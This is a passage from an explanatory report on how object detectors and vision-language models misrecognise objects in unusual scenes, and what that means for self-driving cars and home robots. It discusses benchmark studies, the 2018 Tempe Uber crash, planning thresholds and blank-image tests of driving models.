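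Tests with noise over the object give somewhat better evidence that a scene can mislead. When an object did not fit its scene and moderate noise covered it, the model named 9.7% correctly if the noise covered the whole picture, but only 4.3% if the rest of the scene stayed clear. For original objects, leaving the scene clear lowered accuracy only from 47.4% to 44.3%. The odds account predicts this pattern when pixel evidence is weak.

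The scene can also help a model recognise an obscured object that belongs there. Merlo and colleagues found this on average with the heaviest noise, and the effect was clearest in the unedited photographs. When that noise covered only the object, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B named 7.3% of the fitting objects, compared with 0.9% when it covered the whole picture. For objects that didn't fit the scene, the figures were 0.6% and 1.2%. These percentages are based on a handful of photographs, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

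Merlo and colleagues' own images contain no people or animals. The collection they started from leaves them out because they strongly attract human attention, and the researchers also excluded animals from the substitutes. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether models would recognise a child on a road or a cat in a laundry basket.

### Putting the object in a different scene

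Zlotnikov and colleagues tested five object detectors of different designs. For their main experiment, they used 1,079 photographs with one labelled object each, from 30 classes including people, dogs, sheep and cars. They cut out each object and pasted it into 30 photographs of other places, softening its edges and adjusting its brightness to match.

To choose the backgrounds, they needed a number for how well an object suits a place. They used *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a place actually occur together with how often they would by chance:

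NPMI = log[P(object, place) / (P(object) × P(place))] / (−log P(object, place)).

NPMI runs from −1 for things that never occur together, through 0 for things that occur together as often as chance predicts, to 1 for things that always occur together. Suppose that in 10,000 photographs, 100 contain a pizza and 100 show a pizzeria. Chance predicts that one photograph would have both. If 50 have both, the ratio inside the first logarithm is 50, and NPMI is log 50 / (−log 0.005), or about 0.74. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

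They estimated these frequencies by running a separate detector over about 1.8 million photographs of places. A detector that tends to miss objects in unusual places would undercount them there, so the scale may contain some of the bias the researchers wanted to measure.

On the new backgrounds, all five detectors missed many more objects:

| Detector | Change in misses | Change in inventions |
|---|---|---|
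| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% |

These changes are relative to each detector's results on the original photographs. A 227% rise would take a miss rate from 2% to 6.5%, or from 10% to 33%, and the consequences on a road would be very different. The detectors invented fewer objects partly because Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds without detectable objects, which left less to report wrongly.

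The rise in misses also depends on how the researchers chose the backgrounds. As a control, they ranked places by how closely the spelling of their names matched that of the object's name, which is effectively a random order. Misses still rose by 40% to 126%, so part of the effect probably comes from moving an object to any new background. When they ranked places by how often COCO's captions mention them with the object, misses fell for three of the five detectors, and the changes ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise. The figures of 90% to 227% therefore apply to one selection of backgrounds and don't measure how much unusual scenes matter in general.

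Pasting is a less likely explanation for the pattern. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing, and the relation between fit and detection kept the same general shape. When they replaced everything around the objects with a solid colour, misses rose by only 13% on average. In a roughly comparable test on pictures that often had several objects, natural backgrounds raised misses by 24% to 72%. An unfamiliar scene thus seems to do more harm than no scene, so losing helpful context can't be the whole explanation.

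In the most useful check, Zlotnikov and colleagues scored how well 36,335 objects in unedited COCO photographs suited their surroundings, then divided the objects into five equal groups by score. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the worst-fitting group than in the middle group. The pattern therefore isn't just a product of digital editing, but this doesn't show that context caused it, because objects in unusual places may also be smaller, further away or more hidden.

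The group with the *best* fit also had 8% to 23% more misses than the middle group. As fit improves, accuracy rises and then falls, and misses follow a U-shaped curve. The simple odds account doesn't predict this, since a scene that strongly suggests an object should make it easier to detect. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes, such as an object's usual size or lighting, and do worse when an object matches only some of them. That could well apply to pasted objects, but it is less convincing for unedited photographs, where the size and light are real. Crowding may be another reason, since the places most typical of books or chairs tend to be full of them, and detectors have trouble separating overlapping objects.

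### Lost candidates and low confidence

A detector can miss a sheep in two ways. It may draw a box around the sheep but give the box a score too low to report, perhaps 0.15 when the threshold is 0.25, or it may draw no box around it. Lowering the threshold recovers the first kind of miss but not the second, and it also makes the detector report more objects that aren't there.

Zlotnikov and colleagues told the two apart by counting *candidates*, which are boxes that score at least 0.01 and closely match the object's true box. The area shared by the two boxes had to be at least half the total area they covered. On the fifth of backgrounds that suited the objects worst, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5% from its level in the original photographs, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Both falls are relative, so an average confidence of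 0.80 would drop to about 0.77. On the middle fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 3.6% and confidence rose slightly.

This comparison makes the loss of confidence look smaller than it is. The average includes only objects that had a candidate both before and after the change of background, and these are presumably the easier ones. If a new background lowers an object's score from 0.30 to 0.005, the object counts as a lost candidate and is left out of the average. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore lowered the reporting threshold step by step to 0.01, which recovered only some of the missing objects. Most scores either stayed high or fell to zero.

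A planner could slow down in response to the 2% in the deer example, but for many of the objects lost here, the detector outputs no usable score. A monitor that checks for low confidence would also fail to catch these misses, because the remaining boxes have nearly normal scores.

### Why detectors miss and VLMs also invent

The detectors in *ContextShift* responded to unusual scenes mainly by reporting fewer objects, while the VLMs in ORIC-Bench made both kinds of error. The tests themselves explain part of this difference, so it is not entirely due to the type of model.

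Zlotnikov and colleagues gave their detectors a picture and recorded whatever they reported, so nothing prompted the detectors to look for an absent object. Li and colleagues named an object in every question, and half the time it was a plausible object that wasn't there. When they gave the same kind of prompt to Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, it reported 45% of the absent objects, more than most of the VLMs did. Naming the object may therefore matter as much as the type of model. Merlo and colleagues told their VLMs that there was an object at a certain position and asked what it was, so the usual error was to misname the object rather than fail to report it.

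The words a VLM has already written can also affect which objects it reports. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, had two older VLMs write free-form descriptions of 2,000 pictures. Of the objects that one model invented, 20% were the object that most often appeared in the training data alongside something already mentioned in the description. For the other model, the figure was 16%. A model that has written "fork" may go on to write "knife" partly because of its own earlier word. The researchers didn't vary the scene, though, and a real fork in the picture often suggests the same objects as the word "fork", so the two influences are hard to separate.

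VLMs and detectors may still process an out-of-place object differently. Merlo and colleagues measured how much LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B's internal calculations drew on the object's part of the picture compared with the rest. The object's share was larger when it fitted the scene poorly, even when the model then misnamed it. This suggests that the model detected something unusual but misnamed it, whereas the detectors often produced no box. But the question had already directed the VLM to the object's location, and a robot searching a room by itself wouldn't have that help.

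Developers can therefore predict a model's likely errors better from how a product uses it than from the model's type. For example, Kodiak's repeated queries for "emergency vehicles" resemble Li and colleagues' questions, and could lead the VLM to report a fire engine that isn't there when the vehicle is outside a fire station. A detector that scans the road for any object it was trained to recognise is more likely to miss a sheep.

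### From photographs to moving vehicles

A model has one chance to recognise an object in a still photograph, but a car's cameras give it many. Repeated frames of a similar scene add less information than their number suggests, as the camera-trap results showed, but movement adds new information. A sheep walking across a street shifts against the background and changes shape in ways that a bin bag does not. None of the three studies tested video, so they can't show how often an error in one frame lasts long enough to matter. A test on single photographs would count a half-second miss and a three-second miss the same, but at 50 km/h the car loses 7 metres of stopping distance in the first case and 42 metres in the second.

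The studies also used only ordinary colour images. A car's lidar or radar may detect a solid object in the lane even when the camera model misses it, so the car can brake for an obstacle it can't identify. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the sensor data, and a model trained on all the sensors together could learn to discount unexpected objects in the lidar data too. Zlotnikov and colleagues leave video, tracking and other kinds of sensor data to future work.

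COCO's photographs also differ from a vehicle's view, because they usually have a chosen subject, while a car's cameras record whatever is in front of them. A detector trained on road images will have learned different context priors, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in these tests. The researchers selected awkward combinations on purpose, so their results estimate how often a model fails when an object is out of place, but not how often a car or robot encounters such an object. Estimating the risk per kilometre or per hour in the home would require both rates.

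None of the three studies tested a frontier VLM released in 2026. The most prominent model they tested was GPT-5 (the August 2025 version), and current models may well have a lower miss rate than its 29%. Retraining on out-of-place objects reduced errors in both ORIC and *ContextShift*, so the weakness isn't permanent. But an 8-billion-parameter model did as well as GPT-5 on ORIC-Bench, which gives some reason to doubt that greater general ability removes the weakness.

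## When a wrong label leads to harm

Most recognition errors don't injure anyone. If a car's software labels a parked van as a truck, the car drives past it as it would with the correct label. A *safety-relevant recognition error* changes what the machine does in a way that can injure a person or an animal. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors, applies a similar rule, under which a perception error can become a planning error only if it alters something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's existence, position, class or future path.

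In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors could matter in this sense. For each car or truck the system missed, they calculated the hardest braking the self-driving car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For each one it detected that wasn't there, they calculated how much speed the self-driving car would have lost by braking for it. In two public collections of driving recordings, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the method ignores lanes. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical weren't in the self-driving car's path.

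A self-driving car's software can fail in four ways when there is a dog at the kerb. It may mislabel the dog as a bin bag. It may fail to detect the dog, so the planner receives nothing at that spot. It may recognise the dog but wrongly predict that the dog will stay put. Or it may get all of this right but respond badly, by keeping the car at the same speed.

Recalls by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, show that a correct label isn't enough. According to a 2025 NHTSA record, a stopped taxi could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. According to another, when a vehicle edged out of a driveway and then halted, a taxi travelling above 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep coming. The car's response also matters. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a careful driver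 slows down when a situation looks risky, so braking quickly once a collision is imminent doesn't prove that a car drove well.

### The argument that names hardly matter

If a machine only has to avoid whatever is in its way, it may not need to know what anything is. The argument has four premises:

1. A machine can injure only by hitting something, so it is safe if it stays out of occupied space.
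2. Its sensors detect everything solid enough to matter.
3. It can work out where the occupied space will be over the next few seconds without knowing what occupies it.
4. It can keep out of all occupied space and still do its job safely.

If all four are true, a wrong name can't cause an injury.

This argument is strongest for a car with lidar, which measures the distance to surfaces whether or not the software can classify them. The software can enter those measurements in an *occupancy grid*, a map divided into cells that records how likely each cell is to contain something. The remaining area is *free space*, which *Free Space Estimation using Occupancy Grids and Dynamic Object Detection* (2017) defines as the space where the car can drive without a collision.

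Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, put the argument formally. Call the areas that the obstacles cover O₁, O₂ and so on, up to Oₘ. The car reaches its destination safely if its position always stays outside

O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ Oₘ,

the combined area of all the obstacles. The car needs the outline of this combined area, but it doesn't need to know where one obstacle ends and the next begins, or what any of them is.

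They built a safety layer on this principle. It finds obstacles from the geometry of the lidar points, and overrides the main driving software if that software has overlooked something the car could hit. Because the method has no learned expectations about streets, a street can't bias it against a sheep. Engineers can also state its limits in advance. In a simplified example, Bansal and colleagues suppose that it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

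y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar. Say a is 0.4 cm per metre and b is 2 cm. The method then detects a 10 cm obstacle from 20 metres away. A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 53 km/h, so that would be its speed limit. Nobody can calculate a similar guarantee for a large neural network.

Zoox uses a related design. The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox's taxis have a separate collision checker, with its own perception, that can reject a path planned by the main system. A Zoox job notice, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes the checker as combining geometric methods and deep learning and running alongside the main software. Zoox therefore uses the checker as a backup and still relies on the main system to understand the scene.

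### Where the argument fails

A car can injure its passengers without hitting anything. A flooded underpass, for example, may have nothing sticking up from the water, so a map of obstacles could show it as free space. The car needs to recognise deep water to avoid driving into it.

Sensors also miss some solid objects. Thin obstacles such as wires and branches are hard for depth sensors to detect. In *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023) labelled thin obstacles in the training images for drones, so that the network would preserve them when it compressed the depth data. The labels helped the drones detect that an obstacle was there at all. Smoke can return lidar points as if it were solid, and it can also hide a person standing behind it.

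The premise about movement is weakest for a car. At 30 mph, a car with the same reaction time and brakes needs about 2.2 seconds to stop. In that time a bollard doesn't move, a child running at 3 m/s covers almost 7 metres, and a dog running at 8 m/s covers almost 18. If the software can't distinguish between these, it can allow for the possibility that any object might move like a dog, but then the car will hardly be able to drive down a street. If it instead predicts that every object will continue its current motion, the car won't slow down for a child standing at the kerb.

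Past movement helps predict an object's path once the object has started to move, but it can't distinguish a stationary child from a stationary bollard. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that an object's class is valuable for predicting its path. Zoox's main system predicts the movements of vehicles, people and animals up to 8 seconds ahead, according to Amazon Science's *how the zoox robataxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. Developers can also combine the two approaches. The driving system in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) forecasts which parts of the road will be occupied, with separate layers for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

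Even with perfect detection and prediction, a self-driving car shouldn't avoid everything in its path. A plastic bag drifting across a motorway and steam rising from a manhole both take up space but are harmless, and a car that brakes hard for them can cause a crash behind it. A home robot can't avoid everything either, because it has to touch things to be useful. A robot picking up washing from a basket has to distinguish the towels from a cat asleep among them, though both take up space.

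A car doesn't need to identify a large, solid object already in its lane to avoid it, so a geometric check can catch some of the worst recognition errors. But a geometric check can't replace recognition when the right action depends on what the object will do or whether the machine should touch it.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The car's records, which NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out, show how the software labelled the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph:

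| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
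| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

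Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes a similar effect in simulated motorway driving. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the perception data for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as new when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds later on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

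Uber's software also assumed that pedestrians would cross only at or near a marked crossing, so it did not assign them a goal of crossing anywhere else. It could still project a pedestrian's path from their speed, but only while it continuously labelled them as a pedestrian. The assumption about crossings was a poor one for city streets. Uber had reason to know this because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect people to cross away from marked crossings.

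The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but hit her at 39 mph.

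Even after all the wrong labels, braking at once could have made the impact much less severe. If the car had built up to its braking limit of 7 m/s² as quickly as Uber's later software allowed, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests it would have reached her at about 23 mph, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in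 the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The Tempe crash certainly involved a context error in prediction, because engineers had written the software to predict a different goal for the same pedestrian near a crossing. It is less clear whether the changing labels were contextual misrecognition. The NTSB says that the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crossing, but its fuller explanation concerns goals and paths, and it also notes that the system could identify pedestrians. Darkness and the bicycle at her side may equally have caused the labels to change. To find out, a tester would have to recreate the scene at a marked crossing, with the same pedestrian, bicycle and light, and see whether the labels became stable. The NTSB describes no such test.

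Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation still placed her away from a crossing, but Uber had made other changes too, so the result doesn't show why the old version mislabelled her.

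The crash also gives some support to the argument for avoiding obstacles without naming them. Bansal and colleagues cite it among four fatal crashes to argue for better obstacle detection, but radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so detection wasn't really the problem. The labels did harm partly because Uber had made the tracking depend on them. If the software had tracked her as an unnamed moving object and kept her past positions, it could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

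### Why a probability is safer than a label

Uber's planner treated each label as a fact, so a change of label changed the whole prediction. A planner that receives probabilities can prepare for several possibilities at once. Take the dark shape beside a city street that has a 2% chance of being a deer. Suppose that hitting a deer is 200 times as bad as stopping for nothing, and that stopping would prevent the collision. If p is the probability of a deer, the expected cost of driving on is 200p and the expected cost of stopping is 1 − p. Stopping is better when

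200p > 1 − p, or p > 1/201,

which is about 0.5%. At 2%, driving on has an expected cost of 4 and stopping has one of 0.98. The car should stop, even though the shape is almost certainly a shadow.

The planner can't make this comparison if the detector discards every report that scores below 25%. That cut-off would be right only if a miss were 3 times as bad as a needless stop, because the odds at 25% are 1 to 3. Kaul and colleagues used a cut-off of 10%, which would be right only if a miss were 9 times as bad, and which would also discard the deer.

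These ratios assume that a score of 0.02 means a 2% chance, which is often not true of detectors. Kaul and colleagues caution that their single cut-off gave different balances of errors for different detectors. Developers would have to check scores against actual outcomes, especially the very low scores that matter here. If a detector never formed a candidate box for the deer, there is no score to pass on.

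Waiting for a clearer view has a cost too. For a stationary obstacle, the formula that Kaul and colleagues use for the necessary braking is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t)),

where v is the car's speed, R is the distance to the obstacle and t is the reaction time. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with an obstacle 30 metres away and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car has to brake at about 3.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. If the software hesitates for one second, the figure rises to about 7.1 m/s², which is emergency braking. After a second and a half it is about 15 m/s², more than the 10 m/s² that they take as a car's physical limit.

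The harm from a perception failure also depends on where it happens. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found in its model that the same failure rate reduced safety more on open roads than at intersections when cars drove fast, but more at intersections when they drove slowly.

Needless braking can also injure people. NHTSA investigated Zoox after reports that its vehicles braked suddenly and were hit from behind. It counted four crashes and three injuries before closing the investigation with a recall. A falsely detected object can also slow a car for a long time without sudden braking. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a detector reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, and they put the total unnecessary loss of speed at 26 km/h.

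The right threshold therefore changes with the traffic. If a lorry is following so closely that a sudden stop is ten times as harmful, a miss is only 20 times as bad as a needless stop, and the threshold rises to 1/21, or nearly 5%. A 2% chance of a deer no longer justifies an emergency stop. It may well justify easing off the accelerator, which does little harm and gives the cameras more time, but the planner can choose this only if the 2% estimate has been kept.

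### How a home robot differs from a car

The same recognition error has different consequences in a kitchen than on the road. The illustrative figures below are for a 2,000 kg car at 30 mph and a 30 kg robot at walking pace.

| | Car | Home robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 13.4 m/s | About 1 m/s |
| Energy of movement | About 180,000 joules | About 15 joules |
| Main ways to injure | Impact, running over | Squeezing, burning, cutting, falling on someone |
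| Contact with objects | Almost always to be avoided | Necessary for most tasks |
| Is stopping safe? | Usually, if following traffic can stop | Usually, unless the robot is balancing or holding something dangerous |

The car has about 12,000 times as much kinetic energy as the robot, so a collision with it is far more likely to kill. But speed is a poor measure of the danger from a robot's hand. A gripper can crush a hamster even if it closes slowly, and a robot can scald a child while barely moving.

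*Semantically-Aware Strategies for Stereo-Visual Robotic Obstacle Avoidance* (2021) proposes that robots keep different distances from different objects, because some collisions are more dangerous than others. In a home, a robot may have to brush past a curtain, keep well clear of a toddler and take hold of a mug, so its choice of distance and force depends on recognising each of them.

Stopping does not always make a car or home robot safe. A stopped car becomes a danger to a person lying beside it when it starts moving again, as the Zoox recall shows. A two-legged robot may need its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power could make it fall on someone. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil has to put it down somewhere safe before it stops.

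A home robot, however, can usually take the time to check. Pausing for two seconds before lifting a pile of washing has almost no downside, so even a very small chance that a cat is inside justifies it. During the pause, the robot could look from the other side or gently lift a towel to see what is underneath.

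## Whether driving models answer from the image or from expectation

A VLM can also get a driving question wrong because it makes little use of the picture. If it is shown a sunny street and asked whether the driver should turn on the headlights, it may answer "yes" because questions about headlights usually come up at night or in rain, or because "yes" sounds cautious. The expectation comes from the wording of the question or from usual driving practice, and the answer tends to stay the same whatever the picture contains. In contextual misrecognition, by contrast, the scene itself points to the wrong answer.

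Testers can find out whether a driving model is answering from expectation by asking it the same questions with a blank image. If it scores as well without the real image, its score isn't evidence that it can interpret a road scene. Testers can also change something in the image that should affect the answer, such as the weather, and check whether the answer changes.

### Removing the picture

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) ran the blank-image test on 12 VLMs, including GPT-4o and two models tuned for driving. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 images and 20,498 questions about what other road users are doing, what they will do next and what the car should do. Each model answered questions with clean images, with images damaged in 15 ways, such as by fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and with a black image.

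One set of multiple-choice questions asked how a nearby road user was moving and offered three options. People got 93.3% of these right with the picture. The models did much worse, and several did equally badly without it:

| Model | Correct with the picture | Correct with a black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
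| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The three large drops don't necessarily mean that those models interpret pictures better. Random guessing would get about a third of the questions right, so scores of 17.5% and 23.5% probably include many refusals to answer. Refusing is the right response to a black image, but it doesn't show how well a model interprets a clear one.

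The questions also contained clues to the answers. Each one named the camera and the position of the road user in the image, and Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B's guesses without a picture varied with those details. In the dataset behind DriveBench, "going straight" was also the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement. The researchers rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still replied "going ahead" under every kind of image damage. If it did so throughout the test above, its score of 50% means that half the right answers were "going ahead", and GPT-4o's 59% would be only 9 points better than always giving that answer.

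Some models could detect that an image was damaged but didn't mention it unprompted. When the question mentioned the damage, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points, and models began replying that they couldn't determine the answer from the image. A developer could have the system check the image for damage before asking about the road.

The picture also matters more for some questions than for others. Mammen and colleagues added glare, fog, blur and lens obstructions to pictures from French driving theory tests, and no model's accuracy fell by more than about 2 points. On questions about counting and locating objects, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 37.2% with glare, and Alpamayo 1.5's fell from 50.0% to 43.6% with a partly blocked lens. General driving knowledge helps more with a theory test than with counting cars. Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models still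 make some use of damaged pictures, a milder verdict than the black-image results suggest.

### Changing the weather and the wording

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six openly available models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. It derived the correct answers from existing labels for things like the weather and traffic lights.

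On the questions about bad weather, the three best models got 76% to 78% right. Some models strongly favoured one answer, which their overall scores didn't show. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% overall, but PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", while SmolVLM got 43.8% right when it was "yes" and 85.8% when it was "no". Moondream favoured "yes". Its accuracy was 29.5 points higher when the right answer was "yes" than when it was "no", and 39.5 points higher on questions about junctions.

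These figures also reveal how well a model could do by never looking. If p is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes", SmolVLM's overall score is

43.8p + 85.8(1 − p) = 66.7,

so p is about 45%. A program that always answered "no" would therefore score about 55%, only 5 points less than Moondream's 60.1%.

All six models did better on night scenes than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest this is because "yes" is often right at night, when drivers need headlights and lower speeds. That fits Moondream, which scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days. But SmolVLM tended to answer "no" and still did 10 points better at night, so it was presumably using something in the picture.

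To test this more directly, the researchers took 24 clear scenes and made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of each. On average, the models changed their answers in 29% of comparisons, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. Moondream's low figure suggests that it often ignored the weather. The higher figures are harder to interpret because they include both right and wrong changes. Snow, for example, should change the answer about a safe speed but not about whether a bus is ahead. A model that answered at random would also change half its answers.

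The study also included blank images. The main paper gives no accuracy figures for them, but reports that models often gave confident driving advice with no picture and at other times refused to answer. These examples came from a follow-up on cases the models had already got wrong, so they show that models can give advice without a picture, but not how often they do. DriveBench is still the better source for how common the problem is.

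Finally, the researchers reworded the questions. On the weather questions, the models were 79% to 87% consistent when the meaning stayed the same. When a "not" reversed the meaning, five of the six scored between 37% and 52%, around or below chance, while Qwen2.5-VL reached 73%. This is a failure to understand the question, and it could happen even if a model interpreted the picture perfectly. It matters when passengers or robot owners give instructions in their own words, whereas a developer who writes a fixed question for the car's software can avoid "not".

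### Knowing when the picture isn't enough

A camera image often lacks the information needed to answer a question. For example, a single frame may show a van clearly but not whether it is moving. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests how models handle such cases. Each of its 20,151 questions has two versions, one with enough images to answer it and one missing something essential, such as the earlier frames or a second camera's view. A model succeeds only if it answers the first version correctly and declines to answer the second.

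Five openly available models still answered the second version 30% to 71% of the time. The best, Gemma-4-12B, answered 67% of the questions correctly when it had enough images, but succeeded on both versions of only 44%. Qwen3-VL-8B looked most capable on questions about motion, where it answered 83% correctly with enough images, but it also did worst there, succeeding on both versions of about 1% because it almost never declined. A planner receiving its answers would have no warning that some were guesses.

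Training largely fixed this within the benchmark. After Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on paired examples, its rate of answering without enough evidence fell from 30% to 0.4%, and it succeeded on both versions of 81% of the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B started much lower on that second measure but reached about the same level, rising from 17% to 83%. The test scenes were new to the models but came from the same collection of drives as the training scenes, with the same types of question. The result is therefore good evidence that models can learn to decline, but weaker evidence that they would do so on unfamiliar roads.

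### Hazards on Bangladeshi roads

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, buses, market stalls and pedestrians often share space. The models correctly judged whether a major hazard was present 88% to 89% of the time. But 89% of the pictures contained one, so always answering "yes" would have been correct 89% of the time.

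The models also had to choose the main hazard from 12 categories, including one for scenes with no major hazard. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "rickshaw or easybike" (an electric three-wheeler) for 426 of the 500 pictures, and at most 205 of those answers were correct. It had the best score of the three models, 38.2%, but choosing "rickshaw or easybike" every time would have scored 41%.

This looks like an answer from expectation, but the study can't establish where the expectation came from. Al Maruf and colleagues attribute it to vehicles that stand out in the picture. They also told the models in the instructions that the scenes showed Bangladeshi traffic, which may have suggested rickshaws. Running the models on blank images would help separate these explanations. The study also didn't include a matching set of European or American roads, so it doesn't show that unfamiliar scenes caused the errors.

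The models did worst at judging when a danger would arise, getting 1.6% to 12.4% correct. The annotators had labelled 81% of the pictures "latent", meaning the hazard could still develop, for example when a bus hides part of the road. MiniCPM-V-4.6 never chose that label. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about what counts as immediate, which is hard to judge from one frame, and only one person made the initial label for each picture. InternVL3-8B's failure to rate any of the 58 most serious hazards as serious is harder to explain this way.

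### Whether these results apply to vehicles

A carmaker could fairly object that most of these models are small, openly available and not tuned for driving, and that they answered questions rather than steered a car.

Model size is the weakest of these objections. GPT-4o is not a small model, yet it answered the questions about movement no better with the picture than without it. Models that run inside vehicles also have to be fairly small, like those distilled from Alpamayo 1.5. The objection about the models' age is stronger, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and none of these studies tested the largest models of 2026.

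Tuning can make a model more or less likely to answer from the image. On DriveBench's planning questions, the driving-tuned model Dolphins scored 52.9 with clean images and 61.0 with no images. Xie and colleagues argue that tuning on unbalanced driving data encourages a model to memorise the most common answers. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that tuning on the right examples discourages this, so it matters which examples a carmaker used.

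Outsiders usually can't check whether commercial driving models answer from the image or from expectation, because makers publish few comparable tests. Mammen and colleagues' study has two co-authors at Mercedes-Benz, but it covers openly available models. A maker could run a blank-image test with little effort and publish the result. Until more makers do, commercial models may be much better than the open ones or may have the same weakness.

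How far the objection about answering questions applies depends on the vehicle's design. When a VLM advises a separate driving system, as Kodiak's does by looking for emergency vehicles, answering questions is close to its job. When a VLA produces the car's path, its words may have little connection with its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested this in Alpamayo 1.5 and OpenREAD by inserting written reasons for braking hard, turning or accelerating into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model still had its camera images or the record of the car's recent motion. The correctness of such a model's answers therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will drive safely.

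### When the model drives

The direct way to test whether a model answers from the image or from expectation is to let it drive. In an *open-loop* test, the model plans a path for a recorded scene, and testers compare it with the path the human driver took. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulated car follows the model's plan, so each decision changes the next camera images.

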